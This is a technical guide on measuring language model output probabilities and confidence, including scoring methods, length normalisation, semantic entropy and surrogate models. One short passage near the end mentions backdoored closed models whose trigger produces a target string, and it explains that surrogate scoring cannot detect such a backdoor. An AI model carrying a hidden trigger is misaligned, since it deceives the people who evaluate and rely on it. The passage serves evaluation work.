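Scoring the same response twice with the same model and settings can give slightly different results. Computers round every intermediate result, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a common 16-bit number format. Just above 1, BF16 numbers are about 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds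 up to 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added. In the 32-bit format FP32, both orders give the same result.

A model run involves enormous numbers of such additions, and their grouping depends on how many requests the processor handles together (the batch size). According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), variation in batch size is the largest source of differences between runs. A user who sends the same request twice may therefore get different results because the number of other people's requests in the batch changed. As a remedy, LMSYS describes replacing the relevant calculations with versions that group the additions the same way for every batch size.

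The differences can be large enough to change which token is most likely. Yuan and colleagues show a case in which the next token "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent in one hardware set-up and 46.64 percent in another. In the second, "have" was more likely by a hundredth of a percentage point, so greedy decoding chose it instead, and the output differed from that point on.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez et al., 2026) measured this variation in four models on several kinds of processor. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably between runs, and those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. Softmax explains part of the pattern. If rounding shifts one token's logit by a small amount $\delta$, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)\delta$, which is tiny when $p$ is near 0 or 1. But the log-probability changes by about $(1-p)\delta$, which is tiny only when $p$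 is near 1. A memorized string whose tokens all have probabilities near 1 should therefore have a stable score, while a string with many unlikely tokens may not, even though the probabilities of those tokens barely change.

These errors accumulate over a long response. If each of 100 token probabilities is off by 1 percent, the product will typically be off by about 10 percent if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 2.7 if they are all in the same direction. Errors of this size hardly matter for deciding whether a probability is nearer to one in ten or one in a million, but they may matter for comparing two similar models. For such comparisons, it is sensible to score everything in the same number format on the same hardware with the same batch size, or to repeat the scoring with several batch sizes and report the spread.

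### Models that reason before they answer

For a model that writes a reasoning trace first, the procedure covers only one of the traces that could lead to an answer. To estimate the answer's overall probability, sample several traces from the model with its normal settings, append the chosen answer to each one, score only the answer's tokens, and take the mean of the resulting probabilities:

$$P(a \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(a \mid x, r_i)$$

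Suppose four traces give the answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97. The mean is 0.74. Three of the four traces make the model look almost certain, and anyone who scored only one of those would conclude that the answer hardly ever varies. In fact the fourth trace reached a different conclusion, and something like it may happen about a quarter of the time. (With only four traces the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 0.24.)

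Answer probabilities this close to 0 or 1 are expected, because the model has usually written down its conclusion by the end of a trace and the answer mostly repeats it. A score of 0.99 then reflects how reliably the model copies its conclusion more than how likely it was to reach that conclusion. The uncertainty comes from which trace the model samples, so the way to improve the estimate is to sample more traces rather than score the answer's tokens more precisely.

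The average has to use probabilities, although the rest of the calculation uses logarithms. Averaging the four log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.37, half the correct figure, because the one very low value dominates.

Two shortcuts measure something else. One is to close the trace immediately and score the answer, which gives its probability without reasoning. That can be very different from its probability with reasoning. The other is to treat the greedy trace as representative, but it is only one trace, and it may not even be reproducible. Yuan and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with greedy decoding on a small set of competition mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, because small rounding differences early in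 a trace led to different reasoning later. In FP32, accuracy did not vary.

If a provider hides a model's reasoning traces, outsiders can't compute the probability of an answer given the trace that precedes it. They can only estimate how likely the answer is by asking the question many times and counting how often that answer appears.

### Measuring how much of a book a model can reproduce

Cooper and colleagues used one-run scoring to examine a factual dispute in copyright lawsuits over AI training. Authors have described language models as machines that store copies of their books, while companies have said the models hold only statistical patterns. The researchers tested 14 models with downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 that several developers had used for training.

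They took the first 100 tokens of each book, used the first 50 as the input, and computed the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. Then they moved ten characters forward and repeated the calculation, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 such passages. They computed the probabilities for sampling at temperature 1 and top-k with k = 40. They didn't need to include an end token because they were measuring the probability that the continuation begins with these 50 tokens, whatever comes after them.

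The researchers counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold is strict, because 50 tokens at 0.90 each have a joint probability of only 0.5 percent, and reaching 0.1 percent takes a typical token probability of 0.87. To check that ordinary predictable prose could not pass, they scored books published in 2025, after the Llama 3.1 models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage came close to the threshold. In a novel of about 62,000 passages, the most likely one had a probability of around 1 in 10 quadrillion.

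For each book, they then computed the share of its characters that lie in at least one continuation above a given probability. The contrast between *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, was enormous:

| Model | Book | Share at 1% or more | Share at 10% or more | Share at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
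| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most models had memorized little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B reached the 0.1 percent threshold on only about 0.6 percent of passages drawn at random from the whole collection. An average like that is almost no help in determining how much of a particular book a model memorized, which is what a court has to consider.

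The shares also depend on how much of the book the model gets as input. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, Llama 3.1 70B's share at the 0.1 percent threshold was about 12.5 percent with 50 tokens of input and nearly 80 percent with 800. The figures exclude near-exact copies.

The test supplies genuine text before every passage, so a high share doesn't by itself mean that someone could extract the book from the model. The researchers tried that separately with *Harry Potter*, giving Llama 3.1 70B only "Mr. and Mrs. D" and using beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations at each step. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. At chapter breaks it tended to produce an end token, which the researchers had to replace with the next chapter heading.

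## Turning token probabilities into a confidence score

A response with a sequence probability of 0.004 may be a wild guess or a long, correct answer. To judge which responses to trust, people therefore turn the token probabilities into a confidence score, a number that should be higher for reliable responses but need not be a probability. The simplest scores use only the next-token probabilities from a single run of the model over the response. They combine these probabilities in different ways, so two scores can rank the same pair of responses differently.

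### Five basic scores

Let $p_1, \dots, p_T$ be the probabilities of the $T$ tokens in a response.

- **Total log-probability** is $\sum_t \log p_t$, the logarithm of the sequence probability. Every token that isn't certain lowers it.
- **Geometric mean** is $\exp\big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log p_t\big)$, the sequence probability's $T$-th root. Its inverse is called perplexity. A perplexity of 4 corresponds to a choice among four equally likely tokens at every step.
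- **Arithmetic mean** is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t p_t$, the ordinary average.
- **Lowest token probability** is $\min_t p_t$, which ignores everything except the least likely token.
- **Mean token entropy** is $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t H_t$, where $H_t = -\sum_v P_t(v) \log P_t(v)$ and the sum covers every token $v$ the model could have written at step $t$. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, so high entropy means low confidence.

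Suppose a response has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.95, and a single alternative has the remaining 0.05 at each step. Now replace one of the 20 with a token whose probability is 0.01.

| Score | All tokens at 0.95 | One token at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Total log-probability | −1.03 | −5.58 |
| Sequence probability | 0.36 | 0.004 |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Perplexity | 1.05 | 1.32 |
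| Arithmetic mean | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.20 | 0.19 or 0.42 |

The odd token makes the sequence probability 95 times smaller but barely changes the arithmetic mean. A confidence score should drop sharply if the token is a wrong digit in a calculation, but not if it is a rare surname or an unusual opening word. The lowest token probability is the most sensitive to such a token, but it also tends to fall as responses get longer. If 1 token in 100 has a probability below 0.05, a 500-token response is almost certain to contain one.

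The table gives two values for entropy because entropy doesn't depend on which token the model picked. If one other token had probability 0.99, the model was nearly certain of that token, so the entropy at that step is only 0.06 and the mean falls slightly. If 100 tokens had probability 0.01 each, the entropy at that step is 4.61 and the mean doubles.

The three averages often rank responses similarly, and the choice among them matters much less than the choice between a total and an average. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested the three averages on mathematics problems with eight open models and found average AUROCs of 0.738 for the geometric mean, 0.732 for an entropy score and 0.727 for the arithmetic mean.

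### The length problem

Sequence probability and average token probability can rank the same responses differently. A five-token response with a probability of 0.80 per token has a sequence probability of 0.33, while a 100-token response at 0.95 per token has a sequence probability of 0.006. The model is therefore about 55 times as likely to produce the exact five-token response, even though it assigns a higher probability to each token of the longer one.

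Extra words can lower a reply's total log-probability without changing the answer. *UMAS* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers a multiple-choice question about multicellular organisms, reads two other answers and then replies again. It picks the correct option both times, but the log-probability is −13 for the first reply and −41 for the second, which is wordier.

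The usual remedy is length normalisation, which divides the total log-probability by the number of tokens. Exponentiating the result gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, found that length normalisation improved the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs in translation and speech recognition, with one exception. They suggest that long translations in that case were more likely to contain a token the models had failed to copy correctly, which averaging would have hidden. The example above shows how averaging can hide an unlikely token. One token at 0.01 lowers the geometric mean from 0.95 to 0.76 in a 20-token response, but only to 0.94 in a 500-token response.

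*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls the adjustment an ad hoc solution. The adjusted scores aren't probabilities of responses. In the Sistine Chapel example, the two answers' sequence probabilities of 0.48 and 0.32 become geometric means of 0.69 and 0.68, which add up to 1.38 before any other answer is included.

Length normalisation is harmless if the values are only used to rank responses, but it causes problems when they are added up. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues sampled answers to 500 trivia questions and used the probability left over for unseen answers as a measure of uncertainty. With true sequence probabilities, this worked about as well as a standard entropy method. With length-normalised values and no end tokens, it was the worst method they tested, and it got much worse as they drew more samples. A likely reason is that an uncertain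 model gives many different answers, and each one adds a sizeable normalised value to the sum. The leftover then shrinks for the questions where it should be large. Because this version also omitted end tokens, the test doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from normalisation.

Dividing a score by the response's length doesn't remove the effect of length. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores changed with length when Llama 3.1 8B translated, summarised and solved school mathematics problems. Longer responses looked less reliable by total log-probability but more reliable by perplexity and mean token entropy, which both average over tokens, so normalisation reversed the bias. Translation quality was mostly unrelated to length.

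Vashurin and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from length, then subtract the prediction from the actual score. Suppose the uncertainty score is the negative log-probability and the line predicts 1 plus 0.1 per token. A 10-token translation with a score of 3 then has a corrected score of 1, and a 60-token translation with a score of 6 has a corrected score of -1, so the longer translation ranks as more reliable after the correction. They report consistent improvements, including for scores that already divide by length.

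But length sometimes does predict quality. In the same experiments, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell as responses got longer, presumably because harder problems need more steps, while longer summaries were slightly better. For these tasks, the correction adds back the relationship between length and quality, which requires some examples with reference answers.

### Does normalisation help in practice?

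The effect of normalising log-probability depends on the task. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2024) compared total and normalised log-probability on three question-answering benchmarks with three models. Normalisation raised AUROC by 1 to 4 percentage points on two benchmarks and lowered it by less than 1 point on the third.

*UMPIRE* (Lau, Dao and colleagues, 2026) found even smaller effects for short answers to questions about images. Its score combines how much sampled answers differ in meaning with the average of $1 - p$, where $p$ is an answer's sequence probability. Replacing $p$ with the geometric mean changed AUROC by at most 0.01 on any of five benchmarks, sometimes up and sometimes down.

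They recommend raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers. Normalising long answers makes sense for their formula, which uses the term $1 - p$. A response of 1,740 tokens, the average length in their long-answer test, has a probability of about $10^{-39}$ if each token has probability 0.95. For long responses, $1 - p$ is therefore practically always 1 and can't distinguish between them. A score based on log-probabilities doesn't have this problem. Their long-answer test compared the normalised version with other methods but not with the raw version, so it doesn't show how much normalisation helped.

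On mathematical reasoning, normalisation can do serious harm. *TokUR* (2025) tested how well log-probability separated correct from incorrect solutions by a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Benchmark | AUROC, per-token average | AUROC, total |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.690 | 0.737 |
| MATH500 | 0.554 | 0.794 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.538 | 0.826 |

Two other scores in the same test, Self-Certainty and DeepConf, showed the opposite pattern. Both are higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. On MATH500, Self-Certainty had an AUROC of 0.712 as an average and 0.238 as a total. An AUROC that far below 0.5 means that the total usually ranked incorrect solutions above correct ones. The total adds up positive numbers, so it gives long solutions high confidence, whereas a total log-probability gives them low confidence. Reversing the total's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.762,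 better than the average. This suggests that the totals work on these problems largely because they track length.

The length controls in *UMAS* test that explanation directly. The paper studies multi-agent systems, in which several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The researchers used two such systems, two models and five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, programming and general knowledge, making 20 combinations with 200 questions each. They calculated AUROC in the ordinary way and again within bands of similar length:

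| Score | AUROC | AUROC within length bands |
|---|---|---|
| Length alone | 0.663 | 0.560 |
| Total log-probability | 0.621 | 0.584 |
| Perplexity | 0.560 | 0.579 |
| UMAS score | 0.745 | 0.693 |

Token count alone predicted errors better than either standard score, total log-probability or perplexity. Total log-probability beat perplexity in 19 of the 20 combinations, but the two performed almost equally among outputs of similar length, so most of its advantage came from length. Adding total log-probability to a prediction based on length improved AUROC by only 1.8 percentage points on average, and the improvement was statistically significant in 5 of the 20 combinations.

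The UMAS score averages the total log-probabilities of every agent's response in every round, after adjusting them for how confident the other agents were. It contains information beyond length, because adding it to the prediction based on length improved that prediction by 5.6 points. Most of its advantage comes from using the whole exchange. A plain average over all the responses already reached an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.745 for the full score. Rebuilding the score from per-token averages lowered its AUROC to 0.700.

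A score that relies on length may also stop working when the setting changes. If an operator tells the model to answer briefly, wrong answers also become shorter, so a threshold chosen on the old responses will accept more of them.

### Weighting the tokens that carry the answer

Totals and averages treat a filler word in the same way as the word that answers the question. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model asked what Neil Armstrong did on July 20, 1969. Its response repeats the date and mentions Buzz Aldrin before getting to the Moon landing. The probabilities of the date and of Aldrin's name have little to do with whether the response is right. A weighted score gives such tokens less influence:

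$$C = \exp\Big(\sum_t w_t \log p_t\Big), \qquad \sum_t w_t = 1$$

With equal weights $w_t = 1/T$, this is the geometric mean. Suppose a model answers one question correctly with "Well, it's Canberra" and another incorrectly with "It's Istanbul". Ignoring punctuation, the word probabilities are 0.05, 0.80 and 0.98 for the first answer and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. The geometric means are 0.34 and 0.52, so the wrong answer scores higher because the right one opens with an unlikely word. If the city's name gets a weight of 0.9 and the other words share the remaining 0.1 equally, the scores become 0.84 and 0.33.

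The weights are hard to find automatically. A method called TokenSAR deletes each token in turn and uses a second model to measure how much the meaning changes. Lin and colleagues instead prompt the model to check whether its own response answers the question. They ignore the verdict and weight each response token by the attention it receives during the check. Attention is the set of internal weights that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. A model has hundreds or thousands of attention components, called heads, and many are irrelevant to the answer, so the researchers use the ten whose weights best predict correctness on 1,000 questions with known answers.

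For the Mistral 7B model on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, AUROC was 0.692 for total log-probability, 0.711 for the per-token average, 0.726 for TokenSAR and 0.767 for attention weighting. The gain was smaller on TriviaQA, where total log-probability scored 0.888 and attention weighting 0.908. The gain also depends on having suitable examples for choosing the attention heads. When the researchers chose them on a different benchmark, attention weighting's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.767 to 0.727. Attention weighting also requires access to the model's internals as well as its probabilities.

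### Several good answers share the probability

Weighting can't help when several good responses share the probability, as with the desert animals. Suppose a model gives its best translation of a sentence a probability of 0.3. The other translations may include two that are equally good, or they may be dozens of poor ones with probabilities of 0.03 or less each.

Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, distinguish these cases using the 100 most probable responses that a search finds. One of their scores divides the probability of the best response by that of the $k$-th best. If the tenth-best translation has probability 0.001 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, the ratios are 300 and 10. The other rescales the 100 probabilities to add up to 1 and sums their squares, which gives a high value when a few responses have most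 of the probability.

They tested both scores on two small older models, BART and Flan-T5, measuring how closely each score's ranking of outputs matched their ranking by quality (1 is a perfect match). For BART's translations from Russian, the match rose from 0.53 with the average token probability to 0.78 with the sum of squares. At least one of the two scores beat all existing methods on six of nine datasets for BART, but on only four for Flan-T5. The gains were weakest for summaries, where even 100 candidates may cover too few of the good responses. Finding that many candidates also takes far more computation than scoring one.

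### Counting divergent tokens in reasoning

Most tokens in a long piece of reasoning are routine, so their average probability is usually high whether or not the answer is right. Li, Liu and colleagues began with a method that multiplies together the probabilities of only the tokens that attention links to the final answer. They replaced each of those probabilities with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the number of selected tokens. Confidence generally matched accuracy better after this change, so they tried counting tokens instead.

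Their method, Divergent Token Confidence, works as follows:

1. The main model writes its reasoning and answer.
2. A second model, usually a smaller one from the same family, reads the same text and gives its own next-token probabilities at every position.
3. At each position, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart the two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are. It equals $H\big(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(P) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(Q)$, where $H$ is entropy. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no token in common.
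4. Every position where the divergence exceeds a threshold counts as a divergent token. The researchers set the threshold for each model family using 100 practice problems.
5. The count $m$ becomes a confidence score, which starts at 0.95 for $m = 0$, falls by 0.09 per divergent token, and stays at 0.05 from ten onwards.

A second version raises the arithmetic mean of the token probabilities to the power $m + 4$, so that responses with the same count can still have different scores.

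The tests used models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems, from MATH-500 to the harder AIME competitions. The count alone had an average AUROC of 0.753 and the combined version 0.808, compared with 0.727 to 0.738 for the plain averages. The count did better than the geometric mean on MATH-500, with an average AUROC of 0.82 against 0.68, but worse on AIME 2025, with 0.72 against 0.81, possibly because many solutions to hard problems have ten or more divergent tokens and so all get the minimum score. The combined version reached 0.83 on AIME 2025.

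The reported gain in calibration is larger but harder to interpret. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 13 percentage points for the count and 33 to 42 for the plain averages. Before measuring it, the researchers selected equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so giving every response a score of 0.5 would have produced a gap of zero. The models' real accuracy ranged from 9 to 89 percent. On a benchmark where a model is right 89 percent of the time, plain averages near 0.95 would be much less misleading than they were on this balanced sample.

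Longer reasoning also contains more divergent tokens, so the count might be another stand-in for length. In a test of one 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, accuracy fell from about 98 percent with no divergent tokens to between 24 and 29 percent with eleven or more. With the count divided by length, accuracy still fell from about 98 percent in the lowest tenth of responses to between 45 and 54 percent in the highest. The count therefore contains information beyond length, though length may account for part of the decline. The comparison didn't include total log-probability, which did far better than the per-token average on mathematics in *TokUR*.

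### Choosing a score

For any task, response length is a useful baseline to test on the same labelled examples as the chosen score. If the score doesn't outperform length, the token probabilities add little.

- **The chance of an exact string:** use the sequence probability, including the end token. The other scores don't measure this.
- **Short factual answers:** start with total log-probability and check whether the per-token average does better. If labelled examples and the model's attention are available, weight the tokens that carry the answer.
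- **Translation:** use a per-token average with the remaining effect of length removed.
- **Summaries and other tasks with many good responses:** compare the best response with its alternatives, or add up the probabilities of responses with the same meaning.
- **Long reasoning with one right answer:** use total log-probability and report length beside it. If a second model from the same family is available, try the version that combines the divergent-token count with the mean probability.
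- **Finding a place for a person to check:** look at the tokens with the lowest probabilities, expecting many of them to be harmless.

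## Estimating confidence without access to token probabilities

Every score in the previous section is computed from token probabilities, which several of the companies selling access to the strongest models no longer return. Someone testing such a model has only its text. With enough responses, they can estimate the probability of an output within a margin of error. Several other methods use the text to predict whether an answer is correct, but most of them don't measure how often the model would produce it.

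### What providers return in late 2026

Programs use a commercial model through an API, an interface that accepts a request and returns a response. The rules below come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* (a guide to calling Claude through OpenAI's software), xAI's *Chat Completions*, and a reply to J_Kvt in the Google developer forum thread *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*.

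| Models | Token probabilities | Temperature and top-p |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | Not adjustable |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.7 and later, through OpenAI's software | None | Fixed at 1 and 0.99 |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 and newer | None | Adjustable |
| Google: Gemini 3.x | None | Varies by model |

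Access to log probabilities from OpenAI's models depends on whether the model reasons before answering. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to remove the log-probability settings from any request in which the model reasons first, as Astra and 6.1 Sol always do. The wording implies that the settings work for the other three models when reasoning is off. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2, and the forum reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

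Access can also disappear at short notice. Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A user later reported in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them to two preview models had worked until that day but now returned an error.

APIs that return probabilities usually return only some of them. For older Grok models, xAI offers the log-probability of each token the model wrote and of up to eight alternatives per position. A tester can use these to score the model's own response, but not one the tester supplies, and can't calculate the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary from eight alternatives. Users in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Both returned the probability of each chosen token, but at the time of one survey,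 requesting two or more alternatives caused a server error.

Some APIs ignore unsupported settings without returning an error. Anthropic's and xAI's do this with requests for log-probabilities. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, its API does the same with temperature and top-p when the model reasons, so a tester could report results "at temperature 0.2" that the model produced at another setting. These limits don't apply to models with downloadable weights, where anyone with suitable hardware can read every probability.

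### Counting responses

The most direct method is naive sampling:

1. Fix the input, the event, the judge, the model version and the settings.
2. Send the same input $n$ times, each time in a new conversation. Don't set a seed, because a fixed seed makes the provider try to repeat the same response.
3. Count the responses that belong to the event. Call this number $k$.
4. Report $k/n$ with an interval that shows the random error.

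The familiar interval, $k/n$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, breaks down for small counts. After zero hits it has zero width, as if the tester had proved the event impossible. The Wilson interval doesn't have this problem. With $\hat{p} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, its two ends are

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

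If 12 of 200 responses belong to the event, the estimate is 6 percent. The interval is centred at 6.8 percent with a half-width of 3.4 percentage points, so it runs from about 3.5 to 10 percent. Halving the width takes roughly four times as many samples. With the same hit rate, 48 in 800, the interval would run from 4.6 to 7.9 percent.

With zero hits, the upper bound is simpler to calculate. If the true probability is $p$, the chance of no hits in $n$ samples is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives a 95 percent upper bound of about $3/n$, or 0.3 percent for 1,000 samples. The Wilson formula gives 0.38 percent because it splits the 5 percent between the two ends of the interval. Outputs much rarer than this need other methods, such as importance sampling.

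These intervals account only for random error, not for the judge's mistakes. They are also valid only if every response comes from the same distribution, and a provider may update the model during a long test. xAI's responses include a fingerprint of the system's configuration, which helps to reveal such changes.

Provider settings also limit what a tester can measure by counting samples. Top-p is fixed at 0.99 on recent Claude models, so responses that truncation rules out never appear, however many samples the tester draws. Hidden reasoning traces are less of a problem, because the count already averages over them.

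### Agreement between samples

Repeated sampling can also suggest whether an answer is right, because a model should give the same answer each time if it has learned the fact and varying answers if it hasn't. To measure how much the answers vary, the tester has to ignore differences in wording, as semantic entropy does.

1. **Sample** several responses to the same question.
2. **Group them by meaning.** Two responses usually belong together if each implies the other, and a second model decides this.
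3. **Add up each group's share.** With text alone, this is the number of responses in the group divided by the total.
4. **Compute the entropy** $-\sum_g s_g \log s_g$, where $s_g$ is the share of group $g$.

Suppose ten responses to "Which planet has the most moons?" are "Saturn" four times, "It's Saturn." twice, "Saturn has the most." once, "Jupiter" twice and "Uranus" once. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give $\log 10 = 2.30$. Grouping by exact string would give 1.47, which overstates the disagreement because it also counts differences in phrasing.

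Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023. It became widely known through a 2024 *Nature* study by Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in which it predicted wrong answers better than entropy over exact strings. The original version adds up the sequence probabilities in each group of responses with the same meaning, usually after length normalisation, and rescales the group totals to sum to 1. If a model's probabilities are hidden, only the version that counts the responses in each group works.

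The count-based version needs a reasonable number of samples. With $n$ samples it can't exceed $\log n$, so with one sample it is always zero. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found that the performance of both versions depended on the number of samples, while the probability left over for unseen answers was useful even with one. Calculating that remaining probability requires token probabilities, but the Good–Turing estimate is a rough substitute. It uses the share of responses whose meaning appeared exactly once to approximate the chance that the next response will have a new meaning. In the example, this is 1 in 10.

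Grouping can go wrong when one answer is more specific than another. The usual rule groups two answers only if each implies the other. "Normandy is in France" implies "Normandy is in Europe", but not the reverse, so the rule puts them in separate groups and counts them as disagreement, although both are correct. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues write that entropy methods still need to handle relations between general and specific answers better.

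Two larger problems remain even when the answers are grouped correctly. A model that repeats the same mistake every time has an entropy of zero, so it looks certain. Entropy is also high when a model can give many good answers, as with the desert animals.

A comparison by Hobelsberger and colleagues gives some idea of what a tester loses without token probabilities. They used Llama 3.2 3B, whose probabilities they could read, so they could run both kinds of method on it. Their agreement score is the average similarity over all pairs of five separately sampled answers, with a second model judging whether one answer implies the other. These are the AUROCs for separating correct answers from wrong ones:

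| Method | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one response | 0.573 | 0.700 |
| Agreement, five responses | 0.758 | 0.793 |
| Sequence probability | 0.836 | 0.841 |
| Sequence probability combined with agreement | 0.844 | 0.841 |

Agreement beat stated confidence on both benchmarks but did worse than sequence probability, and adding it to sequence probability barely improved the ranking. So on these questions, agreement seems to work mainly as a substitute for token probabilities, adding little new information and requiring several responses instead of one. However, the model is small, and because the methods ran on separate samples of a few hundred to a thousand questions, small differences between them mean little. The experiments also used a temperature of 0.7, which recent Claude models don't accept.

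### Asking the model

The simplest method is to add a sentence such as "Give your confidence from 0 to 100" to the question. This takes only one request and works with any model, but models tend to be overconfident in their answers, as described earlier.

Asking the model the same question several times can improve the estimate. Hobelsberger and colleagues sampled five answers, each with a stated confidence, then divided the total confidence for the most common answer by the total for all five. If three answers are "42" with confidences of 80, 90 and 85, one is "41" with 95 and one is "40" with 60, the score is 255/410, or 0.62.

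On the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, this raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.736. Most of that gain probably came from measuring how often the responses agreed. The stated confidences averaged 98.8 percent, so they can't have varied much, and when every response states the same confidence, the combined score is the share of responses that give the most common answer (0.60 in the example). On trivia questions, where the model stated lower and more varied confidence, five responses did no better than one (0.690 against 0.700).

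Larger models can do considerably better, as GPT-4.1 did in *Why Don't You Know?*, but Kumaran's results are a reason to be cautious with them too. Before using stated confidence, a tester should check it on questions with known answers from the same subject.

A second approach turns the request into a true-or-false question. The tester shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true, and reads the probability of the next token:

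$$c = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{true}) + P(\text{false})}$$

If "true" has probability 0.60 and "false" has probability 0.15, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 0.80. This has an advantage over asking for a percentage because the model doesn't have to express its uncertainty as a number. The score is calculated from the relative probabilities of the two words.

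Kadavath and colleagues studied this kind of self-evaluation in 2022, and Hobelsberger and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that, with the right prompt, models can sometimes judge their answers with reasonable calibration. In the *Nature* study, self-evaluation predicted errors less well than semantic entropy. Both results come from much older models, so they don't establish how well self-evaluation works on current ones.

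It is also harder to use now because it needs at least one readable token probability. With GPT-6 Astra or a recent Claude model, the tester can only ask for the verdict many times and count how often it is "true". If 16 of 20 verdicts are "true", the estimate is again 0.80, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. If the model reasons before each verdict, the count also reflects variation in the reasoning, so it doesn't measure the probability of "true" straight after the question.

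### Borrowing another model's probabilities

If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, a tester can score its response with a surrogate, a second model whose probabilities are available. The tester uses the one-run scoring described earlier, with the surrogate's own chat template and tokens.

The result is an exact probability, but for the wrong model. Write $P$ for the closed model's distribution and $Q$ for the surrogate's. Averaged over responses that the closed model writes, the error is

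$$E_{y \sim P}\big[\log P(y \mid x) - \log Q(y \mid x)\big] = \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \geq 0$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ that is zero only when they are identical. On average, then, a surrogate makes the closed model's responses look less likely than they are. For a single response the error can go either way. Suppose the closed model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, while the surrogate gives each 0.5. The surrogate's figure is too low for "yes" and five times too high for "no". Nobody can correct these errors without knowing $P$, which is what the tester was missing in the first place.

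Surrogate estimates are least reliable when the closed model has a backdoor. If a trigger makes the closed model produce a target string almost every time, a surrogate without the backdoor will still give that string a tiny probability. A high surrogate score for the string wouldn't be evidence of a backdoor either, since the text may just be predictable.

A surrogate has a better chance of predicting whether an answer is correct. Questions about obscure facts tend to be hard for many models, so a low surrogate probability can be a warning sign even though it comes from a different model. But if both models learned the same popular misconception from similar training text, the surrogate will give the wrong answer a high probability. A weak surrogate may also give a low probability to a correct answer to a difficult question. This second risk grows with the gap in ability between the two models,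 and open models, whose probabilities anyone can read, are some months behind the best closed ones.

### Classifiers trained on how responses change

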